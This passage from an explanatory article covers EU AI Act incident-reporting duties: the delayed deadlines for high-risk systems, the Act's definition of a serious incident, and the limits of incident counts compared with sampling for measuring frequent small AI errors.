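Few of these duties have any effect yet. According to the law firm Cooley, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Most of the rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so in practice the duty to report incidents appears to start on the same new dates.

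The delay was partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply. That is a good reason to postpone accuracy declarations, which mean little if every company measures accuracy in its own way, but a weaker reason to postpone incident reports. A company can report a death without an agreed accuracy test, and the European Commission had already published draft guidance and a reporting template.

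Some parts of the Act apply now, including its bans on certain uses. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, these bans expanded on 2 December 2026 to cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Companies with the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Some of these models power office assistants, but an ordinary wrong answer does not count as a serious incident.

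### Which errors count as serious

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague. The draft guidance lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of malfunctions, according to the law firm Hunton, but a malfunction counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four results.

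An error therefore has to pass two tests before Article 73 requires a report. The system must be high-risk, and the harm must be serious. These invented cases show how they would probably work:

| Error | High-risk system? | Serious incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An office assistant invents a figure in an internal briefing | No | No |
| A public chatbot gives the wrong tax deadline, and someone pays a €50 penalty | Probably not | No |
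| A recruitment tool misreads one CV and rejects a good candidate | Yes | Probably not |
| A recruitment tool consistently marks down women | Yes | Probably, as a breach of fundamental rights |
| A benefits system wrongly stops a payment, and the person goes without essential medicine | Yes | Yes, if it seriously harms their health |

Most of the errors users reported with Copilot and Gennai would meet neither test. A false statement in a social care record could do serious harm, but the duty to report it would depend on how the law classified the note-taking tool.

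### What incident reports add, and what they miss

Incident reports can correct a list of safeguards that makes a system look safer than it is, because a report of harm shows that those safeguards failed at least once. Reports also give regulators a starting point, and NHTSA says the reports on driver assistance have informed numerous investigations.

Incident reporting works best when harm is obvious. A crash leaves damage, witnesses and sensor data, but a person wrongly refused a benefit may never learn that AI was involved. When harm is hard to see, the number of reports depends partly on how well an organisation looks for problems. Suppose one benefits system causes 500 serious errors a year and staff recognise 2% of them as AI failures, while another causes 50 and staff recognise 40%. The first produces 10 reports and the second 20, so the more careful organisation appears to have the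 worse system. Dividing by the number of decisions would not correct this, because the count would still leave out the errors that staff did not recognise.

Penalties for late or incomplete reports should encourage companies to report what they know, but may also discourage them from looking too hard.

The companies' main objection is the work involved. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes about two hours and staff time averages $126 an hour. That comes to around $2.4 million a year for the industry, or $22,000 per company. Some commenters disputed the estimate, but even several times that amount would be modest for companies that put experimental vehicles on public roads.

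The same reporting process would be a poor way to measure small, frequent errors. If an office sends 100,000 AI-drafted letters and 4% contain a mistake that costs the recipient €20, the total harm is €80,000, but no single mistake would come close to qualifying as a serious incident. Lowering the threshold to include these mistakes would produce up to 4,000 reports, which at two hours each would take up to 8,000 hours, and would still miss any mistake that nobody noticed. Checking a random sample of 1,500 letters would take less than 400 hours and provide an estimate of the error rate.
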